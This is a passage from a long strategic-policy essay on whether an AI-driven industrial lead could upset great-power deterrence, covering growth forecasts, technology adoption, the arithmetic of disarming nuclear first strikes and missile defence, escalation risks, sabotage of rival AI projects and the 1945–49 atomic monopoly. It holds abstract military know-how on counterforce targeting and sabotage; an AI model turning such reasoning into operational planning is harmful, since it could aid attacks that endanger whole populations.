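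General-purpose robots would probably shorten the time needed to convert civilian factories to weapons production, since a factory could switch products by changing software and a few tools instead of retraining thousands of people. Explosives, jet engines and the testing of new weapons would still slow conversion. If it took two years, rivals could wait for signs of it and arm in response. But a car industry that could convert in a few weeks would be nearly as threatening as an arsenal. Rivals would then have to judge the leader by what its civilian economy could build, and keeping its army small would do little to reassure them.

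### The case against explosive growth

Most economists expect far less growth from AI than Davidson does. The White House chapter lists forecasts that AI will raise gross domestic product (GDP) by a total of about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over about ten years. The lowest, 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. All the forecasts assume that AI will replace only part of human labour. For AI that replaces all of it, the chapter cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45 per cent a year, and then sets the subject aside. The disagreement is therefore largely about what AI will be able to do. Binder fairly complains that Acemoglu's analysis essentially froze AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years, but Binder and Davidson assume that AGI arrives.

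Economists also argue that a few tasks which resist automation would hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu tested this with a simple model. Suppose automation makes every task nearly free except a fraction f, and people and other resources move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

**f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)**

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly more of one task makes up for too little of another. If a tenth of tasks resist automation and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. With ρ at −2, which makes the bottleneck tighter, it rises 32-fold. Even if no task can make up for another at all, output rises tenfold, because ten times the resources go into the remaining tenth. If half of all tasks resist automation, the gain when ρ is −1 is only fourfold.

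The model assumes practically unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu admitted that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. A large gain may also take a long time. A tenfold rise in output over 50 years means growth of less than 5 per cent a year, a rate that fast-growing countries have already reached.

The objection that depends most on politics is that governments might regulate AI, by restricting large training runs or requiring humans to supervise it in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they defined as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, for decades. The restrictions would have to be worldwide and lasting, and the rewards for breaking them would be huge. International rivalry also makes restraint harder. Binder points out that if the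 United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

GDP may be the wrong measure for military purposes. If robots made manufactured goods almost free, those goods would count for little in GDP, and most spending would go on things that still needed people, such as childcare or live music. GDP growth could then look ordinary while a country's drone output doubled every year. Binder forecasts physical output for this reason. The bottleneck argument is weaker for an economy that a government has directed towards a few kinds of weapon than for one that provides everything people want.

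### Adoption and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the power a country gains from a technology with many uses depends on how widely its whole economy adopts it, which takes decades. The country that invents an important technology, or dominates the new industry around it, therefore does not necessarily gain the most power from it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because its many mechanical engineers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through dozens of industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms outside the computer industry made better use of computers, and Japan never overtook the United States.

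Ding emphasizes training many ordinary engineers over the work of a few star scientists. If he is right, a country cannot win a lasting advantage through a short lead in the best models, and is less likely to lose one by falling a few months behind. Rivals would have time to respond, which favours peace in the bargaining model. But a gap from better schools and better-organized firms could last a long time, because rivals cannot acquire those by hacking into a laboratory.

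RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly describes the competition as a marathon of adoption instead of a sprint to AGI. It is less clear who is ahead. Ding has argued that China is much better at innovating than at spreading new technology through its economy. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues instead that China may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports and power grids. An article from Harvard D3 likewise contrasts China's emphasis on the physical economy with the American emphasis on cognitive work. The robot figures support the Stimson Center's view for manufacturing, where adoption matters most for making weapons. Ding's optimism about the United States seems better founded for office work and software.

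An industrial explosion would weaken Ding's theory, since a country with AI that could do any job would not have to train engineers first. Binder expects AGI to enter the economy more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or railways. Past technologies spread slowly mainly because people had to reorganize their work around them, and it is uncertain how much of that reorganizing AI could do itself.

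### Growth and model gaps in late 2026

AI has so far given the United States an investment boom, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that its effect on productivity growth was still small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper largely completed in June, they attributed the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Firms were adopting the technology quickly, but most used it lightly or not at all.

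In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the boom. He calculated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by November, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect was small because the United States imported about three-quarters of the extra investment. Furman described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

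The White House had given a much larger figure, crediting AI investment with growth at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. Imports probably explain much of the difference, because they count as investment but add nothing to domestic output. A construction boom raises output whether or not the finished data centres make anyone more productive, so the White House figure does not rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, although the White House said it seemed to.

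These imports support Davidson's point about trade, because American spending on AI is also building up industry in the countries that make the equipment. There is also no sign of an industrial explosion in American construction. Binder expects one to begin with investors outbidding each other for the machinery and builders needed to put up automated factories, but Furman reports that spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22 per cent over the past year. None of this shows what would happen if AI could replace most workers, but a rival looking at these figures would have no economic reason to hurry.

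The gap between models is also small. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the best ones show roughly how far a country can get by copying. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the leading American one was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap for cyber skills, which matter more to armed forces. These figures leave out models that companies have not released, so the true American lead could be larger.

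The value of a 93-day lead depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing. If physical output doubled every year, a country that began automating 93 days before an equal rival would produce about 19 per cent more than the rival. China's existing advantage in manufacturing is three times as large. If output doubled every month, the leader would produce about eight times as much as its rival, and if it doubled every week, about 10,000 times as much, provided that raw materials lasted. A government that expected yearly doubling would have time to copy the leader and catch up, but one that expected weekly doubling would have to decide what to do in less than three months, before the leader had built much.

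## Whether AI could find and destroy a nuclear arsenal

A country that outproduced its rival four to one still could not safely invade, however many drones it had, if even a few of the rival's nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack and reach its cities. If the stronger country could destroy all of those weapons, or shoot down any that survived, the rival would have to rely on conventional forces that had already fallen far behind. In the 2025 proposal, the first position is subnuclear dominance and the second is a strategic monopoly. Much of the danger in a broad lead therefore depends on whether AI could turn subnuclear dominance into a strategic monopoly.

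A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, and a "splendid" first strike leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with.

North Korea is the usual evidence that a small nuclear arsenal can offset a huge disadvantage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic weight but little power to coerce it. The example is imperfect evidence, because North Korea's artillery near Seoul and its alliance with China had helped to discourage an invasion for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006.

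### What protects an arsenal

The table gives estimates from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

| Warheads, January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| On missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Usable stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantling | 1,342 | 1,020 | 0 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |

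Deterrence depends on how many of these warheads would survive an attack. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern boats are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single boat would have gained very little.

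Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which can be hidden in tunnels or under netting and never stay anywhere for long. Silos cannot be hidden, so their protection comes partly from thick concrete and large numbers, and partly from launch on warning, a policy under which a government that detects incoming missiles can fire its own before the attack arrives.

A government must also be able to order retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. If an attack destroyed Britain's government, submarine commanders would open a letter of instructions from the prime minister. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if a nuclear strike cut off its leaders, and the Modern War Institute reports that Russia apparently still maintains it.

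AI could help an attacker against all of these defences, though not equally. Trucks are probably the most exposed, because AI is already good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to spot them in satellite images, and the United States collects more images than its analysts can examine. At sea, AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines, and steer underwater drones that follow them once found. It could also search for flaws in the networks that carry launch orders, and help missile defences tell real warheads from decoys.

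Many countermeasures are cheap. A defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a country can do all of this without AI as advanced as its attacker's. They cite Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

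But defenders do not always adapt quickly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to change its submarines and how it used them. Deterrence survived because the United States never came close to locating every Soviet weapon at once, but by a smaller margin than Soviet leaders probably realized.

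### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the chance of destroying all of them is

**0.95^100 ≈ 0.006**

or about 0.6 per cent. On average, five launchers survive. If the attacker improves its chance against each launcher to 99 per cent, its chance of complete success rises to about 37 per cent. To have a nine in ten chance of destroying them all, it would need about 99.9 per cent against each. And if the defender answered the improvement to 99 per cent by doubling its launchers, the chance of complete success would fall to 13 per cent.

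In practice the strikes would not succeed or fail independently, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide them all. If a sensor network finds every launcher 99 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time, each launcher has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, as before, but the attacker now has a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all. Dependence can also work against the attacker. If it has perfect aim but only 99 missiles for 100 launchers, each launcher again has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, but one always does. The chance of destroying every launcher could therefore be anything from 0 to 99 per cent, even though each launcher's chance of surviving is the same.

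Someone planning an attack on a nuclear arsenal could perhaps measure how well an AI system finds individual missile trucks. But a hidden flaw that let all the trucks escape together might not show up until the attack itself, when the whole arsenal would be available for retaliation.

Missile defence could help the attacker more than better aim would. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, with independent outcomes. If it can also intercept nine out of ten surviving warheads, and each missile carries one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent. If each missile carries three, the chance is 26 per cent. A mediocre first strike combined with a good but imperfect defence may therefore be more dangerous than either alone.

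### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by providing a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his conclusion, if correct, also applies to economic and military dominance short of superintelligence.

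His main objection to the first strike is its complexity. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time, and thousands of machines and people would have to perform as intended. AI can learn to run a complicated air traffic system because the system operates every day, but nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Even a brilliant AI would therefore have no test data to estimate the strike's chance of success. It could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about the enemy that only an attack could check.

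Fearon also argues that there are things no intelligence could know. If a general chooses between plans by tossing coins in a private room, a computer cannot predict the choice, because it cannot get the information it would need. A defender can randomize the movements of its launchers or the paths of its missiles in the same way. Fearon does not dwell on the limit of this argument, which is that randomness protects a weapon only while there are gaps in the attacker's view. An attacker whose satellites could watch a launcher without interruption would not need to predict where it was going. Randomness therefore works best alongside netting, tunnels and decoys.

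Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon mentions underwater drones and small devices that agents could smuggle into a country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If sensors could find missile submarines anywhere in the oceans, the great powers could move them to large lakes. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal and China Lake Qinghai.

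Fearon also doubts that cyberattacks would work. Nuclear powers already keep much of their launch equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more thoroughly. The effects of a successful attack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry in that case.

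He concludes that even AGI would not make it safe to seize much of a nuclear power's territory, but he assumes that the defender has arranged its forces well and keeps adjusting them. His conclusion seems most likely to hold for Russia and the United States, which have many weapons of several kinds, and somewhat less likely to hold for China, which has long kept most of its warheads in storage.

Edward Geist of RAND, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, makes a stronger claim. He argues from theoretical computer science that combining many sensors' readings into one reliable picture may be too hard for any computer when the target is an entire arsenal. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. But an attacker would need more than an approximate picture, because one overlooked submarine could destroy dozens of cities.

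Geist also thinks "fog of war machines", with their decoys and false signals, could allow deterrence to hold, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. The Modern War Institute points out that uncertainty could discourage a first strike, because the attacker could not trust what it saw, but could also encourage governments to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

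### Windows and partial success

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly agree with Fearon, but they pay more attention to timing. They ask whether AI will improve an attacker's abilities faster than its rivals can adapt their forces. If it does, even for a year or two, a window of vulnerability opens. A rival might not notice the most dangerous kind of window. For example, China could not observe a sudden, large improvement in how well the United States analyses the images and signals it already collects.

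They doubt that a leader would exploit such a window. A president would have to trust an AI system's conclusion that it had found every Chinese weapon and identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb. But the American arsenal still had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have guaranteed victory, which weakens the precedent.

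A leader might also settle for destroying only part of a rival's arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that an attack which destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that the ability to limit the damage makes threats more believable. If that view is right, AI could change a crisis without making a splendid first strike possible. A leader who expected to lose two cities would have slightly less reason to back down than one who expected to lose 20, and the rival would know this.

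### The case that AI could break deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that a splendid first strike, one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate, has always been physically possible but too expensive. The attacker has to stop the enemy from launching on warning, find its submarines and mobile launchers, hit its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then buy satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in numbers that no country can afford today.

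The most unsettling argument is that accurate missiles could make a counterforce strike less horrific. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so planners gave them large warheads whose fallout would have killed millions. Very accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people. He observes that governments have started wars with similar death tolls.

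Pimpale's cost estimate depends on how much aerospace work happens in offices. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, he finds that research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. But if AI made both free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since part of the price of components pays for the engineering that went into them. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Still, a tenfold reduction looks closer to the best case than to a central forecast.

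He does not specify how large the lead in AI would have to be. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes AI that does most programming and routine office work in the 2030s but is not necessarily superintelligent. It estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could build what it needed in two to five years, and it puts the current American lead at seven months. But a follower that stayed seven months behind would have the leader's original abilities long before the leader had finished building. Pimpale's scenario therefore needs a lead that lasts for years. He thinks one could emerge if laboratories became more secretive and AI sped up its own development.

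Pimpale thinks the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the enemy's trucks and submarines are at their bases. A worried defender could spoil it by sending more of them out. He replies that the leader's AI would find a way around each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce new ones. That may well be true of complicated countermeasures, but it is less convincing for simple ones such as netting and extra tunnels.

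Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider a much larger lead, in which only one country has AGI. They are unsure whether deterrence would fail even if that country had the equivalent of tens of millions of brilliant scientists working on weapons. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with swarms of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines that hackers cannot reach directly, and churning seawater still limits how far a submarine's noise carries.

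Pimpale is thus more confident than Goldstein and Salib, even though he assumes less intelligent AI and a smaller lead. This is because he relies on mass production, whereas they mainly ask what superior intelligence could discover.

### What factories could do without superintelligence

Pimpale compares the two sides by a cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against the defence. He imagines AI cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000, which would reverse the ratio, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring the price to $1 million and leave the two sides even.

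A country with a broad lead might not need a favourable cost ratio, because it could outspend its rival. The leader in Binder's calculation has four times its rival's output, and would spend four times as much if both devoted the same share of output to this contest. If cancelling a missile cost ten times as much as adding one, the rival could still add missiles two and a half times as fast as the leader could cancel them. At one to one, the leader could cancel four for every one the rival added. But the ratio would move back towards ten to one if the rival copied the cheaper manufacturing methods, because its missiles would become cheaper too.

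Missile defence would be expensive, but not implausibly so. Winter-Levy mentions a plan to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If costs fell tenfold, the plan would cost $17.5 billion a year, about 2 per cent of current American military spending. North Korea has about 60 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 90, so a defence on that scale might then be useful against Russia too.

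Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In 2025 an American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000, because most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. At that ratio, 100,000 could stop about 60 missiles. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but it would be far too little against an arsenal that had escaped one.

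Factories help less with finding submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers flooding the oceans and space with autonomous sensors, but argues that counterforce alone is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. The attacker would still have to destroy every target before any of them could fire, while the defender could cheaply add camouflage and decoys. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies could remove the sensors, so adding sensors would yield less information there than in most of the ocean.

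Mass production also takes time, and other countries can watch it happen. Winter-Levy considers this an advantage, because a rival that sees a giant missile defence being built can start on countermeasures. A rival with little industry might not be able to develop countermeasures quickly enough, and would then have to consider attacking the project.

A broad lead would probably not give a country a strategic monopoly over Russia or the United States, but a very large lead that lasted several years might come close, particularly against a smaller arsenal such as China's today. The 2025 proposal treats superintelligence as the likely route to a strategic monopoly. But if interceptors, satellites and accurate missiles can also bring a country closer to one, it could make that progress through the industrial and military competition that the proposal permits.

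### Danger without a disarming strike

A government may behave dangerously merely because it fears losing its deterrent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confidence countries have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. The reasoning is plausible, because a country that thinks it could still retaliate after an attack has no need to use AI to rush its decisions. Evidence is scarce, however, because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems.

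New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads and cites an estimate that Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence, would cost $1.2 trillion. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other and may exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, though that would still be about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. Most of this buildup began without AI, but AI would give each government another reason to continue it.

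China is also moving towards launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda report an American assessment that China's early-warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That makes China's silos harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but its leaders might have to decide within minutes whether an alarm was real.

In September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, Soviet satellites falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a malfunction and told his superiors so. AI might make such errors rarer, but its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that an officer who had come to trust the machine might not question it as Petrov did. The United States and China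 agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not settle how far those humans may rely on a computer's warning.

Other ways of protecting an arsenal carry similar risks. Trucks that leave their garrisons are harder to hit, but they are more likely to have accidents, and their departure may look to an enemy like preparation for war. Letting local commanders launch without orders protects against an attack on the capital but makes unauthorized use more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect that governments afraid of a rival's AGI might resort to "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command.

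Conventional war can unintentionally threaten nuclear forces. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen described how NATO's ordinary efforts to sink Soviet submarines and suppress air defences could also have worn down the Soviet nuclear deterrent. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American commander hunting the conventional ones might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. A faster targeting system would make the problem worse by striking more launchers before Beijing and Washington could talk.

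Two recent cases are fairly reassuring because neither led to nuclear use. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. The attack left Russia with about 60 of its 67 bombers, and during the year Russia dispersed many of them to other bases. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took care to avoid escalation. But Russia's submarines and missiles were never in danger, and the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted only four days. A government that was losing radars, launchers and command posts every hour to an enemy with far better AI might show less restraint.

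### Safe from invasion, open to pressure

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what later became known as the stability–instability paradox. If two countries are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India fought to drive them out but did not cross the line. Nuclear weapons may have encouraged Pakistan to begin the fighting, and they probably helped to keep it small.

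Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to AGI. If deterrence holds, they expect the country with AGI to fight proxy wars with impunity, since nuclear powers do not usually threaten nuclear war over places that are not vital to them. The United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that the first countries to exploit AI on the battlefield might gain "marginal" territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

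A country with a conventional lead would not automatically win these contests. Winter-Levy notes that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have rarely forced nuclear powers to give up anything they cared about, and that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite vastly better technology. Fearon adds that if both sides had penetrated each other's computer networks, neither could trust its own equipment to work, which might make both more reluctant to attack. If only one side had penetrated the other's networks, that side might be more willing to attack.

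The loser of the industrial competition could therefore keep its capital and its territory but lose allies, influence and access to trade routes. The obvious way to defend them would be to rely more on nuclear threats. NATO did this when the Warsaw Pact had more tanks, and Pakistan later built short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could make it depend more on nuclear ones. A broad lead could make a limited war more likely to turn nuclear, because the weaker side would have little else to threaten with.

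## How rivals might answer a broad lead and a superintelligence bid

Besides making nuclear threats, a government that falls behind can steal technology, sabotage its rival's AI, put pressure on the rival's suppliers or start an ambitious project of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime called MAIM, in which they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to aim at AI dominance, including a superintelligence bid. A broad lead in industry or arms is much harder to sabotage.

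| | Superintelligence bid | Broad lead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years, possibly with a sudden jump | Usually decades, perhaps a few years with automated industry |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see the data centres but not the progress inside them | Outsiders can see factories and exports but must guess at military potential |
| Reversibility | The owner can stop a training run but cannot easily prove that no copy of a model survives | The leader can scrap weapons but will keep its skills and factories |
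| What an attacker could hit | A limited number of data centres, and the people and power supplies they need | Thousands of firms spread across a country |
| Clear line | Perhaps the start of fully automated AI research | None |

### Targets and timing

A training project is most vulnerable before the run ends, when a saboteur can corrupt it or wreck the chips. Afterwards, the owner can copy the finished model to other sites, so destroying one building no longer destroys the model. Even a short delay could matter because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. Halting all the leading American projects for six months would more than close that gap if Chinese work continued. But the attacker would have to stop several companies at once, and Mazarr estimates that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets.

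Sabotage works poorly against a growing economy, especially a fast-growing one. After an attack that destroys a tenth of its productive capacity, an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need about three and a half years to recover, while one doubling every year would need about eight weeks. To hold the faster-growing economy at its current size, the attacker would have to destroy half its capacity every year, which would amount to war.

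An automated economy could still have weak points. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists chip plants, power stations and factories that build AI into their products as possible targets, along with laboratories and data centres. If a country's robots all ran on software from a few data centres, a cyberattack on those centres could stop many factories at once. It would also interrupt any superintelligence project there, and the victim might not know whether its rival had meant to stop the factories or the project.

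The two cases are also less distinct than the table suggests. AI can take over AI research gradually, so a government may have trouble telling when research has become fully automated.

### Tolerance or desperation

The lack of a good target could make rivals more patient. Small, deniable sabotage is tempting because it might slow the leader without starting a war. If only a large attack would slow the leader, a rival government would probably face retaliation, so waiting looks better. It can use the time to copy the leader's technology and protect its nuclear forces. The Soviet Union did much the same in the 1980s, when it could not stop the American electronics industry from improving.

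A government that has no limited way to respond to a rival may choose a drastic one. In about 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Stuxnet gave both governments something to try before bombing Iran's nuclear sites, which they did not do until 2025. A state whose rival is pulling ahead across the whole economy might have no similarly limited option. It could blockade the rival's suppliers, threaten war over disputed territory, or try to build superintelligence first.

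A state that falls far enough behind may bid for superintelligence itself. Suppose lasting control of a disputed stake is worth 10, as in the bargaining model, and a bid has a one in five chance of winning it. If the expected losses from accidents and sabotage are 1, the bid is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. A state that expects the peace to be worth 4 will not try it, but one that has fallen so far behind that it expects only 0.5 will. The broad lead will then have caused the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent, and the leader will have reason to sabotage the follower.

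Gambling on superintelligence requires a great deal of computing power. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American firms control about seven times as much AI computing capacity as Chinese firms, while China leads in robots and manufacturing. The United States may therefore be the country most likely to respond to an industrial defeat with a bid for superintelligence.

If one nuclear power's lead over another grows over decades, the rival still seems more likely to tolerate it than not. If the lead grows within a few years, a desperate bid for superintelligence or a blockade is easier to imagine than an invasion, because neither requires leaders to accept a nuclear war at the outset.

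### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That monopoly is the closest precedent for a successful superintelligence bid, although it ended too soon to give the United States lasting control over any other country. It is also relevant to Burdette and Demelash's question of whether a state might go to war to secure such an advantage through AGI.

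Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, urged the West to confront the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

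American officials were usually less direct. The military historian Gentile describes preventive war as a widespread idea after 1945, though its supporters often expressed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. He finds that it still influenced planning.

The United States also lacked the means. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing* points out that it had no real stockpile of atomic bombs in 1945, and that the armed forces' priority was going home. The first joint war plan, in 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked American allies on its borders, but the United States had about nine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* adds that the bombers' short range meant they needed foreign bases.

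Having more bombs did not solve the problem. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor keep its army out of Western Europe. In effect, the Soviet Union could deter an American attack by threatening to overrun Western Europe. In the bargaining model's terms, the United States had a monopoly but not a high chance of winning without heavy losses.

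Bad forecasts also reduced the pressure to act. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A president who had known the true date might have felt more pressure to act, so better intelligence about a rival's progress is not always stabilizing.

Open calls for preventive war were loudest after the US atomic monopoly had ended. In August 1950, during the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to. President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war. The timing suggests that a leading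 state may be most tempted to attack when its advantage is shrinking, but Truman's refusal shows that it can resist.

The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic bomb by building its own rather than sabotaging American bomb factories. Its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project during the war, and they were more useful to Moscow stealing secrets than wrecking equipment. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Stalin also kept a large army in Europe and told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

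Stalin's actions were more careful than his words. He took a serious risk by blocking the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, but his forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city for almost a year. The American atomic bomb probably encouraged that caution, but it did not give the United States the political settlement it wanted in Eastern Europe.

The American atomic monopoly suggests that a rival can endure another state's monopoly if it expects to catch up and has some other way to hurt the leader in the meantime. A rival facing a broad AI lead would probably have both, but one facing superintelligence might have neither. A system that improved itself could widen the gap every month, whereas atomic bombs did not help their owners design better ones.

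### RAND's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, adding one feature at a time. In the first, a single-round game, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This game does not yet include "wonder weapons," so the conflict comes from the economic payoffs.

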